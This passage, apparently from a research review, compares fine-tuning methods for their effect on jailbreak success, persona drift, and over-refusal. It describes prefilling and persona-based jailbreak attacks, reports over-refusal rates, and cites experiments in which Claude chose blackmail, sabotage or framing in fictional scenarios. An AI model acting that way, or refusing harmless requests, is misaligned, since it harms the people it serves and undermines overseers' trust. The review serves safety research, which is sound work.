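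They then attacked the models with five kinds of jailbreak prompt. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the objectives gave similar attack success rates (ASRs) after 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of mathematics. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, ASR had risen most with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO had an ASR of 8.7% and an accuracy of 60.0%, and inoculation prompting had 9.3% and 73.5%. Vennemeyer and colleagues say that KL regularization slowed the rise in ASR but brought "more conservative capability gains", which they show in plots without giving numbers.

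If the objectives were about equal at small token budgets and KL regularization was safer at large ones, KL regularization should have had a lower average ASR over all budgets. On mathematics, it instead had the highest average of the six, 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 6.8% for ORPO. Inoculation prompting also did worse than supervised fine-tuning, at 10.1%. On the other three data sets, every average was between 10.8% and 12.4%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The evidence that the objective matters for jailbreaks is therefore weaker than the title suggests. ORPO's advantage on mathematics may come partly from the unsafe answers it learned to reject, which supervised fine-tuning did not use.

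One reason KL regularization might not protect refusal is that it compares the models on the task prompts, not on harmful requests as SafeGrad does. A penalty for answering mathematics questions differently places no direct limit on how the model answers a request for a weapon. The penalty was also small, with a coefficient of 0.001. (The published formula subtracts the KL term, which would reward divergence, but this is presumably a misprint.)

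The results for personality were clearer. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how often the models endorsed statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Endorsement changed little at small token budgets. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, it rose with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not significantly with ORPO or KL regularization. The models were being trained on mathematics, and the change in persona was an unwanted side effect. In persona training, a penalty that keeps the model's character stable could also prevent it from learning the intended one.

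### Training a safe character into the model

Character training can also serve as safety training. Safe-Role Internalization, the method in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, starts with a fictional person who is honest, kind and good at nearly everything. Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, played this person and answered 240 jailbreak prompts and about 600 questions from personality and values questionnaires. It also turned the questionnaire items into everyday situations, such as meeting new neighbours, and answered those. The target model then learned from the answers alone.

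A control model was trained on the same number of tokens, using ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 prompts. The table shows percentages for the control first, then for the safe role. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes an agreeable opening for the model's answer. The last column shows the percentage of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model fully answered.

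| Starting model | ASR, five test sets | ASR, prefilling | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 15.31 → 8.69 | 42.64 → 16.54 | 30.0 → 54.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pretrained | 7.68 → 1.76 | 65.12 → 23.28 | 24.4 → 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, chat | 20.59 → 21.94 | 17.24 → 28.58 | 26.4 → 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 0.90 → 3.53 | 6.74 → 1.86 | 56.8 → 66.4 |

The safe role clearly helped the pretrained models. But persona developers usually start from chat models, and on both chat models the average ASR was slightly higher with the safe role than with plain refusals. Over-refusal fell in all four cases but remained severe, since even the best model did not fully answer a third of the harmless requests.

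The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having a character. The in-character refusals discuss ethical reasons more than the plain ones do, and Kim and Kim found that training on reasons reduces false refusals without any character. Testing refusals that give the same reasons in an assistant's neutral voice would separate the effect of the character from the effect of the reasons.

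To check the persona, the paper measures the entropy of the model's answers to a personality test, where lower entropy means more consistent answers. Llama's entropy fell from 1.13 to 0.65, but Qwen3-4B's rose from 0.20 to 0.91, so the training made that chat model less consistent. Consistency also does not show how well a model plays its role.

The experiments do not train a second persona after the safe role, so it is unknown whether that role would persist if the model were then fine-tuned to speak as a pirate. A developer might do better to give the pirate persona the same values from the start, by having a safety-trained model answer moral dilemmas and harmful requests in the pirate's voice.

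Work at Anthropic suggests that this kind of training can improve behaviour in situations very different from those in the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios. Training on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%, while training on conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

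These figures measure misconduct by an AI agent, not refusal of harmful requests. Misconduct was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had partly detached from its safety-trained character. A fine-tuned persona with its own name could have the same effect.

### Making refusal independent of the persona

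Persona-Invariant Alignment trains the model to make the same decision about a harmful request whichever character a prompt asks it to play, rather than giving the model a particular character. In *Disentangling Intent from Role*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) use an automated search to find persona descriptions that weaken refusal, then train the model to refuse harmful requests even when prompted with those descriptions.

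The training loss has three parts. A preference loss favours safe answers over harmful ones, and supervised training on ordinary requests limits overcaution. The third part, a consistency loss, is the KL divergence from the model's output probabilities without the persona to those with it, calculated for each harmful request. Training changes only the probabilities with the persona, so the answer with the persona moves towards the answer without it.

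Li and colleagues tested the models on seven sets of harmful requests, with personas from a separate search. The table gives average percentages. The last column covers five sets of harmless requests.

| Model and training | ASR with unseen personas | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training only | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full method | 5.4 | 9.1 |
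| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 30.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised training only | 7.5 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full method | 5.2 | 17.9 |

Without the consistency loss, the ASR was 9.9% on Qwen and 7.2% on Llama. Adding it lowered the ASR by 4.5 points on Qwen and 2.0 on Llama, so most of the protection came from ordinary safety training on prompts that included personas. This agrees with SafeStyle's results, where most of the protection came from refusals in the right format.

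Role-playing ability hardly changed. On CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark, the average score for staying in character went from 2.83 to 2.82 on Qwen and from 2.69 to 2.63 on Llama. This is good evidence that a model can refuse more reliably without becoming worse at playing characters. However, the consistency loss teaches the model to refuse as it would without a persona, probably in a neutral assistant's voice. The benchmark measures ordinary role-play, so it would not show whether the model drops its character when it refuses.

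The theory behind the method is a bound on mutual information, which measures how much the model's output depends on the persona. Li and colleagues prove that this dependence cannot exceed the average KL divergence from the output with a persona to a reference output that ignores the persona. But they train on the divergence in the opposite direction, to which the bound does not apply. If a model complies with a harmful request once in a million times without a persona and once in twenty with one, the divergence in the bound is about 0.49, but the one in the training loss is only 0.05. The training loss therefore gives a weak signal against occasional harmful answers. Low dependence would not guarantee safety either. A model that complied with harmful requests under every persona would show no dependence on the persona, so the safe behaviour has to come from the preference loss.

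All of these personas came from prompts. A fine-tuned model's character is in its weights, so there is no description to remove when computing the reference answer. The original model's in-character refusals could serve as the reference instead, as they could for SafeGrad's KL loss. Using them would extend SaRFT's penalty, which covers only the role-play data, to the requests where refusal matters.
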